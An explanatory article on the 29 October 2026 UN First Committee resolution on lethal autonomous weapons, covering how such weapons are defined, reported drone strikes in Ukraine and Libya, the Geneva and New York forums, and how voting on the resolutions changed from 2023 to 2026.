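# The October 2026 UN vote on autonomous weapons, backed by 163 states

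## What are autonomous weapons, and which UN bodies deal with them?

All 193 UN member states debate disarmament and international security in the General Assembly's First Committee. On 29 October 2026, the committee approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the states in favour called for negotiations on rules for these weapons.

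An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners and newspapers call them "killer robots". The definition depends only on the weapon's two critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. A drone that takes off and navigates by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and orders the attack.

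The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person first activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something around it, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar signal. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a class of things, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore cannot know beforehand which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

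Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, the active protection systems that shield armoured vehicles, and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target). AI allows a much wider choice of target profiles. Developers can train a system on thousands of images until it recognises a category such as "military truck" or "person", but nobody can fully predict what the system will do. The US military defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the ICRC, and the states that discuss them in Geneva agreed on their own characterisation in September 2026.

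### Three drones

Most of the public argument concerns drones, and here the definition is harder to apply than it looks.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot finds the target on video from the drone's camera, decides to attack it and steers the drone there by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. According to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law treats these pilots the same as pilots of crewed aircraft, however far they are from the target. The drone's link to its pilot is a weakness. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target, and the pilots themselves have become prime targets.

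Jamming is the main reason for the next step, a drone that homes in on a target its operator chose. The operator selects a target on the screen, such as a tank. Software then locks on to the image and flies the last stretch on its own, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this "last-mile" autonomy. In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian strike of November 2025 in which a drone lost contact and finished its attack on a Russian tank that a human had selected. Both armies now do this routinely. One Ukrainian firm sells an add-on module for it from $150, and Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

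Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has already picked does not make a weapon autonomous, even if most of the process is automated. In Censor.NET's article *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described an interceptor that automates 95% of the job of shooting down a Shahed attack drone. The headline's "autonomously" fairly describes how the interceptor flies, but the operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike, so it is not the kind of weapon that the UN resolution concerns.

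A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself is an autonomous weapon by any definition. Its operators send it towards an area or a site without choosing a target there. It navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. When it arrives, its software searches the camera images for a kind of object that its developers trained it to recognise and selects one, and the drone attacks. Nobody needs to be in contact with it at any point, so there is no signal to jam or to reveal the operator's position.

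A homing drone and a self-targeting drone can look identical from outside. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that both can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. An agreement that allowed one and banned the other would depend on evidence that investigators can mostly get only from wreckage after a strike. Nearly all reports of actual use are hard to confirm for the same reason.

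### How much use has there been?

Older, defensive autonomous weapons are in service, and the ICRC treats their use as ordinary military practice. Armed forces use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can call off an attack. Mines are the exception, because armies have scattered them with far less restraint. The harm they did led states to restrict mines and then to ban anti-personnel mines.

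This helps to explain some apparently contradictory statements from 25 August 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for new rules. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", according to Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), written for the news agency AFP. Yet the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules on* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use. The most likely explanation is that Gisel was using the ICRC's broad definition, which includes ship guns, while the Associated Press was referring to the newer attack drones. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, which Larson's report attributes to experts, that there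 has been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

For attack drones, the best-documented case comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in *The New York Times*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that near it the software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

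The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals, which shows that no pilot was steering them, but a drone flying to preset coordinates also needs no pilot, and it does not select its target. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, which shows the capacity to recognise objects. The claim that the drone chose its own target rests on the module's unencrypted code, which Ukrainian officials said revealed the kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. The decisive evidence therefore comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters did see debris from two other drones of the same type and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The Russian exile outlet Meduza pointed out in its summary of the case, *NYT* (2026), that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the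 article.

Specialists also disagree about how autonomous the drone was. McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy, because humans picked the general target area. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The *Hindustan Times* counts it as autonomous, since no operator had designated a target. The ICRC's definition supports that last reading, because choosing one object among several at a site is still selecting a target, however small the site. The software's targets were propane tanks, but the drone missed them and killed people it was not aiming at. Even if every detail is accurate, then, the case does not contradict the statement that no one has confirmed an autonomous attack directed at humans.

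Ukrainian officials also say Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. McAuliffe describes an earlier Russian model, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts recovered late-2025 examples that had an Nvidia computer and no hardware for outside communication. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Fedorov, who spoke after leaving office. A former minister's admission about his own forces deserves more trust than an accusation against the enemy, but no evidence for it has been published. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

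A much more dramatic claim, with much less evidence, surfaced in June 2026. Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar had reportedly switched ten drones to a "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. If true, this was an autonomous attack on people two years before Zaporizhzhia. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer in the Ukrainian defence industry. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such systems. McAuliffe mentions autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, just east of Chasiv Yar, but doubts that they selected their own targets, because other reports described them as pre-programmed.

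The Libyan case is still discussed because it comes from UN investigators. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts described fighting from the previous year in which forces of the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of its rival, Khalifa Haftar. In the passage, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces, drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, hunted down convoys and soldiers. The panel added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The "or" leaves unclear which weapons carried out which attacks, and describing the capability does not show that it was used. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy West Point, therefore treats the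 episode as a possible use and notes that the panel did not state for certain that the systems killed anyone.

Reports often name Sudan and the Middle East as places where autonomous weapons are used, but almost always in a list without details. Africanews wrote in November 2026 of alarm over their use "in Sudan, Ukraine, and the Middle East", without naming a weapon or a strike. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) adds Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa, but refers to "autonomous weapons — particularly drones", though not all drones are autonomous weapons. The more detailed reports on the Middle East concern targeting software. *+972 Magazine* and *The Guardian* reported that Israel uses two programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israeli army rejects that description and calls Lavender a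 database for cross-referencing intelligence. In both accounts a person makes the decision, and the ICRC excludes such decision-support tools from its definition of autonomous weapons. The use of drones that pick their own targets therefore remains unconfirmed in Sudan and the Middle East.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has pressed for binding rules since 2013. Campaigners have mostly been careful in describing how widely autonomous weapons are used. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of "growing reports" of battlefield deployment. Activists at the Geneva talks in November described "some select instances" but no widespread rollout, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the same talks, the physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "these weapons enable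 atrocities", which is more than the known cases can support. McAuliffe has no reliable numbers, but reports that drones with any AI guidance, including last-mile homing, seem to make up a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have sent into the war.

### New York and Geneva

States discuss these weapons in two places under the UN's roof, with different members and different rules for taking a decision.

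In New York, the forum is the General Assembly, which decides by majority. Disarmament drafts go through two votes there. The First Committee debates and votes on them in October and early November, and the plenary, the full Assembly, then votes on those the committee approved. The same 193 states sit in both, so the two results rarely differ much. In 2024, the committee approved a draft on autonomous weapons on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The plenary votes quickly, and in December 2025 it adopted more than 60 First Committee texts at a single meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

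The vote on 29 October took place in the First Committee, and a draft becomes a General Assembly resolution only when the plenary adopts it. Press reports don't clearly distinguish the two stages. AFP's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, for example, says the 163 states adopted the resolution "at the UN General Assembly".

No state has a veto at either stage, so a majority can outvote the great powers. Two days before the vote on autonomous weapons, the committee passed a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

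The forum in Geneva is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties (officially "High Contracting Parties"), so more than sixty UN members are outside it. Its parties restrict or ban particular weapons by adding protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and another, Protocol IV, on blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules like to cite Protocol IV because, as the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses, states agreed on that ban before the weapon was in widespread use. A treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW would be another protocol.

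The convention's parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, the main meeting for big decisions. These meetings set mandates, which are instructions to a subordinate body on what to work on and by when. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the mandates on autonomous weapons. A meeting of the parties in 2013 asked for informal expert talks, which ran from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite the group's name, any party may take part, and states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may attend.

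The GGE can prepare a treaty but has no power to open negotiations on one. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument may be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. Because the mandate left this open, governments that disagreed about which they wanted could keep working on the same draft. The group finished that task in September 2026. The seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva that November, was responsible for deciding what should follow.

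Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision passes without a vote if no party formally objects. A single government can therefore block progress when the experts adopt their report, when the parties decide on a mandate, or when they adopt a protocol. In 2021 the GGE failed to agree on any conclusions, and its chair had to attach a personal summary of the discussions to the report. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of opening negotiations. That majority would have been enough under the Assembly's rules, but it was not enough to open negotiations in the CCW.

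Defenders of the consensus rule argue that a treaty on weapons does little if the countries that build them stay out, and that consensus keeps those countries in the talks. But it also lets them set the pace. The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution in the First Committee, where it passed by a margin of 158 votes. Both are parties to the CCW, where either could block a negotiating mandate alone.

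## What did the 163 states vote for in October 2026?

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution on 29 October. Nine states abstained, of which Excélsior names only China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Of the UN's 193 members, 177 took part in the vote, and the 163 in favour make up 84% of the membership. Under the Assembly's rules an abstention counts as not voting, so the resolution needed a majority only of the 168 states that voted yes or no, and it won 97% of them. The 16 absences are weak evidence of what those governments think, because small delegations often miss votes and states with large unpaid dues can lose their right to vote.

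The margin was large but not exceptional for this committee. On the same day, it approved a draft on the illicit trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with the United States against, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). At least two delegations that voted on small arms therefore did not vote on autonomous weapons.

A year earlier the committee had approved a milder text on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The rise to 163 may not mean that any government changed its mind, because eight more states took part in 2026 and the share in favour stayed at 92%. The 2026 text asked for more, but the sponsors seem to have lost almost no support.

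### From "future negotiations" to negotiations

A UN resolution is formally one long sentence with the General Assembly as its subject. The opening clauses, called the preamble, give background and reasons. The numbered operative paragraphs that follow set out what the Assembly requests or decides. Diplomats bargain hard over the verb that opens each one, because "calls upon" is a request for action, while "underlines" only emphasizes a point.

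The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly underlines the need for a comprehensive and inclusive approach and encourages states to continue their exchanges. In the second, it stresses the urgent need to address the weapons in the context of the CCW's aims and to bring more states into that convention. The fourth put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, so it returned to the committee in October 2026.

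In its main request, in the third paragraph, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", the draft provisions that the Group of Governmental Experts was preparing, "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly asked only for work towards completing the elements and set no deadline, and nobody had settled the instrument's legal form. It included negotiations only as a later aim, so a government could vote for all of this in 2025 and still refuse to open negotiations in 2026.

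In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. The earlier request was out of date because the experts had finished the elements in September. After the Geneva conference in November, the ICRC (2026) said states "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states" to "negotiate an instrument", as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). AFP's reporting in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) also describes a resolution "calling for negotiations on rules governing autonomous weapons".

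The ICRC had lobbied for a resolution, so it had a reason to describe the result generously. AFP had no such stake, and its account makes the same central point, so the shift from preparing to negotiating is fairly well supported. The ICRC says states should negotiate "an instrument", which is probably closer to the resolution's wording than AFP's "rules". Both the 2025 resolution and the experts' mandate use "instrument", while "rules" is how a journalist would explain the term to general readers.

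The shift is also roughly what the advocates had requested. In its advocacy paper for 2026, the ICRC asked states to use a First Committee resolution to reaffirm "the urgency of beginning negotiations". In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to declare at the First Committee their "intention to urgently commence negotiations". Both wanted the Review Conference in Geneva, not the First Committee, to start the negotiations by agreeing a mandate for a new CCW protocol. The conference opened 18 days after the vote, so its participants would know from the result how many governments were ready to start negotiations.

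### Did they ask for a binding treaty?

The 163 states probably did not explicitly call for legally binding rules. The best evidence is the ICRC's statement, in which the organisation writes that it wanted a "legally binding instrument" from Geneva but that the 163 states called for "an instrument". The ICRC has campaigned for binding rules for years, so it would have had every reason to mention an explicit call for them. AFP likewise reported that the Geneva conference was to decide on "legally binding rules", but that the resolution concerned "rules".

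The words "legally binding" may still appear in the text, as they did in 2025. In the preamble of resolution 80/57, the Assembly notes "the calls by the Secretary-General" for negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. "Notes" is one of the most neutral verbs in UN drafting. By using it, the Assembly acknowledged António Guterres's calls without endorsing them, so governments that disliked the idea of a treaty could accept the paragraph. A similar mention in the 2026 preamble would not turn the resolution into a request for a treaty.

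The vote count also suggests that the request was broader than the campaign's demand for binding law. About 65 UN members are outside the CCW. Even if all of them voted yes, so did more than 90 of the convention's parties. Yet weeks earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 parties in favour of opening negotiations. Some governments may have changed their positions in the meantime, and others may never have stated one that Human Rights Watch could count. But voting to negotiate "an instrument" is also easier than committing to a treaty, because a political declaration is an instrument too. The vote is therefore good evidence that the 163 states support negotiations, but weaker evidence that they support a binding result.

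### Where, and by when?

In 2025 the Assembly addressed its request to the CCW's parties. Neither the ICRC nor AFP specifies whom the 2026 request addresses, but the resolution clearly did not open negotiations in New York. After the vote, and a week before the Geneva conference, *Excélsior* reported that campaign groups were proposing the General Assembly as an alternative, which they would not have needed to do if the committee had just approved negotiations there.

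This leaves two readings. The committee may have called on the CCW's parties again, in which case it intended the negotiations to take place in Geneva. Or it may have called on states in general and left the forum open. The ICRC's phrase "find a way to deliver" would fit either reading, and so would its complaint that the Geneva conference had missed an opportunity. States that want to negotiate elsewhere can cite the request as direct support for leaving the CCW if it names no forum, but not if it names the CCW.

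The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states that voted yes must be outside it. Those states can't join or block a consensus in Geneva on a mandate. If the resolution again addresses the CCW's parties, they were asking other governments to negotiate.

Neither the ICRC nor AFP mentions a deadline in the resolution. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but with two months left, that was no longer realistic. The timetable was in dispute that October. According to *Excélsior*, Washington had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted to finish within one year. A call to negotiate that set no date would be compatible with both schedules.

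### What else was probably in the text

Sponsors of a recurring UN resolution usually keep much of the previous year's preamble and update the parts that are out of date. The 2025 preamble is therefore a reasonable guide to the background of the 2026 text, though it doesn't establish the exact wording of any passage.

Much of the text restates principles that few governments would dispute. The Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law. It reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. This rule bans nothing new, and governments still disagree about which autonomous weapons it rules out.

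The preamble lists dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for starting or escalating conflicts, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. But the Assembly also recognises that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". Defenders of autonomous weapons often make a similar argument, that more precise machines could kill fewer bystanders. Because the preamble includes both the dangers and this possible benefit, governments that feared the weapons and governments that were developing them could vote for the same text.

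Resolution 80/57 does not define an autonomous weapon or use the phrase "human control", which is central to the campaign's demands. The Assembly instead stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" as a way to ensure responsibility and compliance with the law. A role could mean approving every target, or only deciding when and where to release the weapon, so states that disagree about how much control a person must have can all agree that people have a role.

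Sponsors can also change a text between tabling it and the vote, so a draft is not a safe guide to what states approved, even when the vote comes only weeks later. The draft that 21 states submitted to the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025 listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. The adopted resolution omits it. Courts use international criminal law to prosecute individuals for war crimes, so the omission bears on one of the main worries about these weapons, that nobody may be answerable when a machine attacks the wrong people. The sponsors also replaced "global security and regional and international stability" with the more standard "international peace and security". The campaign quoted the new wording in its report on the committee's vote of 6 November, so the sponsors had changed at least that passage by then.

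The 21 sponsors of the 2025 text included Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. Most were small or medium-sized countries, and none was a permanent member of the Security Council. Neither *Excélsior* nor AFP names the sponsors of the 2026 text.

The tally of 163 to 5 is also for the 2026 resolution as a whole, and doesn't show how many states would have supported a contested paragraph on its own. Any delegation can request a separate vote on a single paragraph, and a government can oppose that paragraph and then approve the whole text. Separate votes are common. In 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to the UN's summary of the session. More than two-thirds of those votes must have been on parts of a text.

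### A committee vote, not yet the Assembly's

The Stop Killer Robots campaign announced the result under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which, like the press reports, doesn't mention the First Committee. The ICRC was more exact in November, describing a resolution "of the First Committee" that the committee had "approved".

UN document numbers distinguish committee drafts from resolutions adopted by the plenary. The 2025 draft was A/C.1/80/L.41, which means draft 41 of the Assembly's First Committee in the 80th session. After the plenary adopted it, it became A/RES/80/57, the 57th resolution of that session. The 2026 vote took place in the 81st session, so the committee draft's number begins with A/C.1/81/L., and the number of any resolution the plenary adopts begins with A/RES/81/.

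Support in the committee grew by seven votes, from 156 in 2025 to 163 in 2026. Comparing the 2026 committee vote with the 2025 plenary vote would wrongly suggest a small decline, because the UN General Assembly records the plenary vote as 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining.

The ICRC and AFP describe a call to negotiate, which would leave every existing weapon in service during the talks. Some websites have reported that the General Assembly declared a moratorium on autonomous weapons, which would ask governments to stop developing or using them for a time, but neither the ICRC nor AFP describes one.

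The next step for the 2026 draft was the plenary, which had voted on its predecessor on 1 December 2025. That text received eight more yes votes and one more no vote in the plenary than in the committee.

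## How did the General Assembly get from asking for views to calling for negotiations?

The resolution of October 2026 was the fourth on autonomous weapons in four years, and states had asked for much less in the first three. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged two days of talks in New York, and in 2025 it asked the CCW's parties to finish the draft that their experts were writing. Austria led the sponsors of the first three resolutions.

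The effort began on 21 October 2022 with a joint statement, which was not put to a vote. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, head of disarmament at his country's foreign ministry, delivered it to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. It was the largest statement by a cross-regional group in the UN's discussions of these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea signed it.

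The 70 states agreed that humans must remain accountable for decisions to use force and that governments should work towards "internationally agreed rules and limits", but they did not say that the rules should be binding. Their examples of suitable measures included "principles" and "good practices", so a government that wanted only a code of conduct could sign. The campaign acknowledged that the signatories disagreed about what form the rules should take. The American signature therefore does not show that the United States wanted a treaty in 2022.

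At the end of the statement, the 70 states urged the CCW's parties "together with all UN Member States" to intensify their work on the subject. Austria and its partners turned that appeal into a resolution over the following year. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago each hosted a conference in 2023, and the sponsors consulted other delegations in Geneva and New York.

### Why Austria went to the Assembly

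The CCW's experts were still meeting, so the move to New York needed a justification. Kmentt wrote to the journal *Arms Control Today* that some states wanted to continue the discussions in Geneva but "not to allow progress towards negotiations of a legally binding instrument". *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Klare, 2023) names Russia and the United States as the states that had used the consensus rule to block such progress. They could not block a text in the Assembly, where a majority could at least put on record how many governments wanted negotiations.

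The Assembly also included the sixty-odd UN members outside the CCW, and it could consider more questions. The Geneva talks centre on humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that they had neglected ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons, and the risk that governments would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting. Some governments wanted to keep those subjects out. In 2023 five states, including India and Russia, voted against a paragraph that merely noted a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The council had adopted that resolution by consensus.

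Russia objected to the whole approach. Its delegate told the committee in 2023 that the expert group was the only suitable forum, because it included the countries most active in the relevant research, and that a second forum would fragment the discussion. The United States voted for that year's resolution, but its delegate warned against any "parallel process" that would weaken the group.

The worry was reasonable, because many small countries cannot send specialists to two sets of meetings, and rules written without the main military powers would not bind them. The sponsors tried to address it by praising the expert group in all three resolutions and presenting the work in New York as a help to the group. The experts went on to finish their elements text in September 2026, so the Assembly's involvement did not wreck the Geneva talks.

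It is unclear whether the Assembly's involvement helped the CCW talks. The CCW's parties gave the experts the task of formulating elements in 2023, the same year the Assembly took up the subject. The timing alone doesn't show that pressure from the Assembly produced the mandate, because both groups of states were responding to the same frustration.

### 2023: a deadline, and a request for views

In October 2023, shortly before the first vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023).

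That left about three years to agree a treaty that governments had not started negotiating. The date had no legal force, but it fit the diplomatic calendar, since the experts' mandate was due to end in 2026 and the CCW's Review Conference would meet later that year. Campaigners could therefore treat the conference as the moment when governments had to decide. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, a few days before the experts' last session.

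The sponsors of the first resolution asked for far less than Guterres did. In resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the problems that autonomous weapons raise. Its only concrete request was for Guterres to report on governments' views and invite contributions from the ICRC, campaign groups, scientists and industry. The text does not contain the words "negotiations" or "instrument", or the 2026 deadline.

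A request for a report is hard to oppose. Before voting on the whole resolution, the committee voted separately on 11 of its provisions. It kept the paragraph containing the main request by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions, although Russia and four other states voted against the whole resolution a few minutes later.

Guterres published the report in August 2024. Human Rights Watch counted 58 submissions, some of them joint, on behalf of more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. According to Klare, many contributors complained that the expert group had achieved little after years of discussion, and some complained that it had not dealt properly with the morality of letting machines kill.

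The Assembly had asked for the "full range of views", so the report collected positions rather than giving the UN's own judgment on what states should do. Although 152 countries had voted for the request, fewer than half that many seem to have contributed. Governments with strong opinions were probably the most likely to write, so the complaints about Geneva may be more common in the report than among UN members generally.

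### 2024: two days of talks in New York

The sponsors wanted to discuss the report in a forum open to every UN member. In resolution 79/62, adopted on 2 December 2024, the Assembly arranged "open informal consultations" in New York for the following year. The ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could take part alongside governments.

The consultations were supposed to cover matters that states had not discussed in detail in Geneva. They were to take place "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate, a phrase that reassured governments worried about a rival process. The sponsors also added a reminder, missing in 2023, that weapons must comply with humanitarian law.

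The sponsors had wanted more. Kmentt told Klare he regretted that the Assembly had authorised only two days of talks and had not focused more explicitly on regulation. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames "a small number of highly-militarised states" that demanded changes to the draft. Human Rights Watch says the United States in particular "vigorously opposed" a mandate for treaty negotiations. Washington then voted for the weakened text in 2024, which showed only that it accepted more discussion.

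The number of sponsors also fell, from 43 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark were among those that dropped out, although all four still voted in favour. Brazil and Malawi joined. A government can withdraw as a sponsor for many reasons, including lack of time, but fewer European states with large armed forces now sponsored the text.

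According to Stop Killer Robots, 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025. That is roughly half the UN's membership and many fewer than the 166 states that had voted to hold them. Attendance is a better guide than the vote to how many governments were actively working on the issue, because voting yes takes a small delegation almost no effort, while two days of talks require a diplomat with the time and some knowledge of the subject.

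The meeting's purpose was to "further the international community's understanding", and it had no mandate to adopt rules or start negotiations. Its most visible result was a mention in the next resolution, in which the Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation" but did not order more.

### 2025: back to Geneva

By the autumn of 2025, the experts in Geneva had a fairly advanced draft, known as the rolling text, and one year left to finish it. Austria (2025) introduced the new resolution in the First Committee on 24 October to encourage that work. Its delegate said that a legal framework "with clear red lines" was still a priority for Austria, but the sponsors did not ask the Assembly to endorse one.

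The Assembly therefore addressed its main request in resolution 80/57 to the CCW's parties. It only encouraged "further exchanges" in place of more consultations in New York, and did not specify when, where or in what form these exchanges should happen.

The sponsors also toned down the passage on Guterres's appeals. In 2024 the Assembly had noted his "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, and added his remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". Talks that had not begun by December 2025 were unlikely to finish by 2026, so "commence" was more realistic. The change also removed the last trace of the 2026 deadline set in 2023.

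Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the Assembly had again failed to call for the urgent launch of treaty negotiations. The campaign had used almost the same words a year earlier. It also objected that there would be no further consultations in New York. Campaigners thought the Assembly was lagging behind governments when it should have been leading them. Two months before the vote, 42 states had said in a joint statement in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

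The campaign claimed that a majority of the international community wanted negotiations on a treaty. The statement by 42 states doesn't establish this, since they are only a third of the CCW's parties. The 2025 votes on individual paragraphs are a rough test of the claim. The committee voted 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions, to keep the paragraph on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee. It voted 135 to 3, with 14 abstentions, to keep the passage that notes Guterres's calls for a binding instrument.

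The resolution as a whole received 156 votes, 21 more than either passage. For the paragraph on negotiations, most of that gap is due to 16 delegations that voted on the whole text but not on the paragraph, which often happens when a committee takes a dozen votes in a row. The other five votes match the rise in abstentions from 8 to 13. So a few governments probably supported the resolution but abstained on its main request, while at least 135 accepted that negotiations should follow at some point. The votes don't show that these governments wanted to start at once, as the campaign did.

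The modest wording won over India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. In 2025 India voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, while insisting that the CCW was the right forum (India, 2025). The wording did not keep the support of the United States, which voted against the 2025 resolution after a change of administration.

### How much did the votes change?

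The table gives each resolution's votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order, and how many of the 193 members did not vote.

| Year | First Committee | Not voting | Plenary | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 16 | 152–4–11 | 26 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 16 | 166–3–15 | 9 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 24 | 164–6–7 | 16 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | 16 | – | – |

Turnout explains most of the larger swings. In 2023, the resolution received 12 fewer yes votes in the plenary than in the committee, and ten more states did not vote. The plenary voted on 22 December, when many diplomats had probably already left for Christmas. The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that five of the resolution's sponsors did not vote: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone. At most two states, Madagascar and South Sudan, could have switched from voting yes in the committee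 to abstaining in the plenary.

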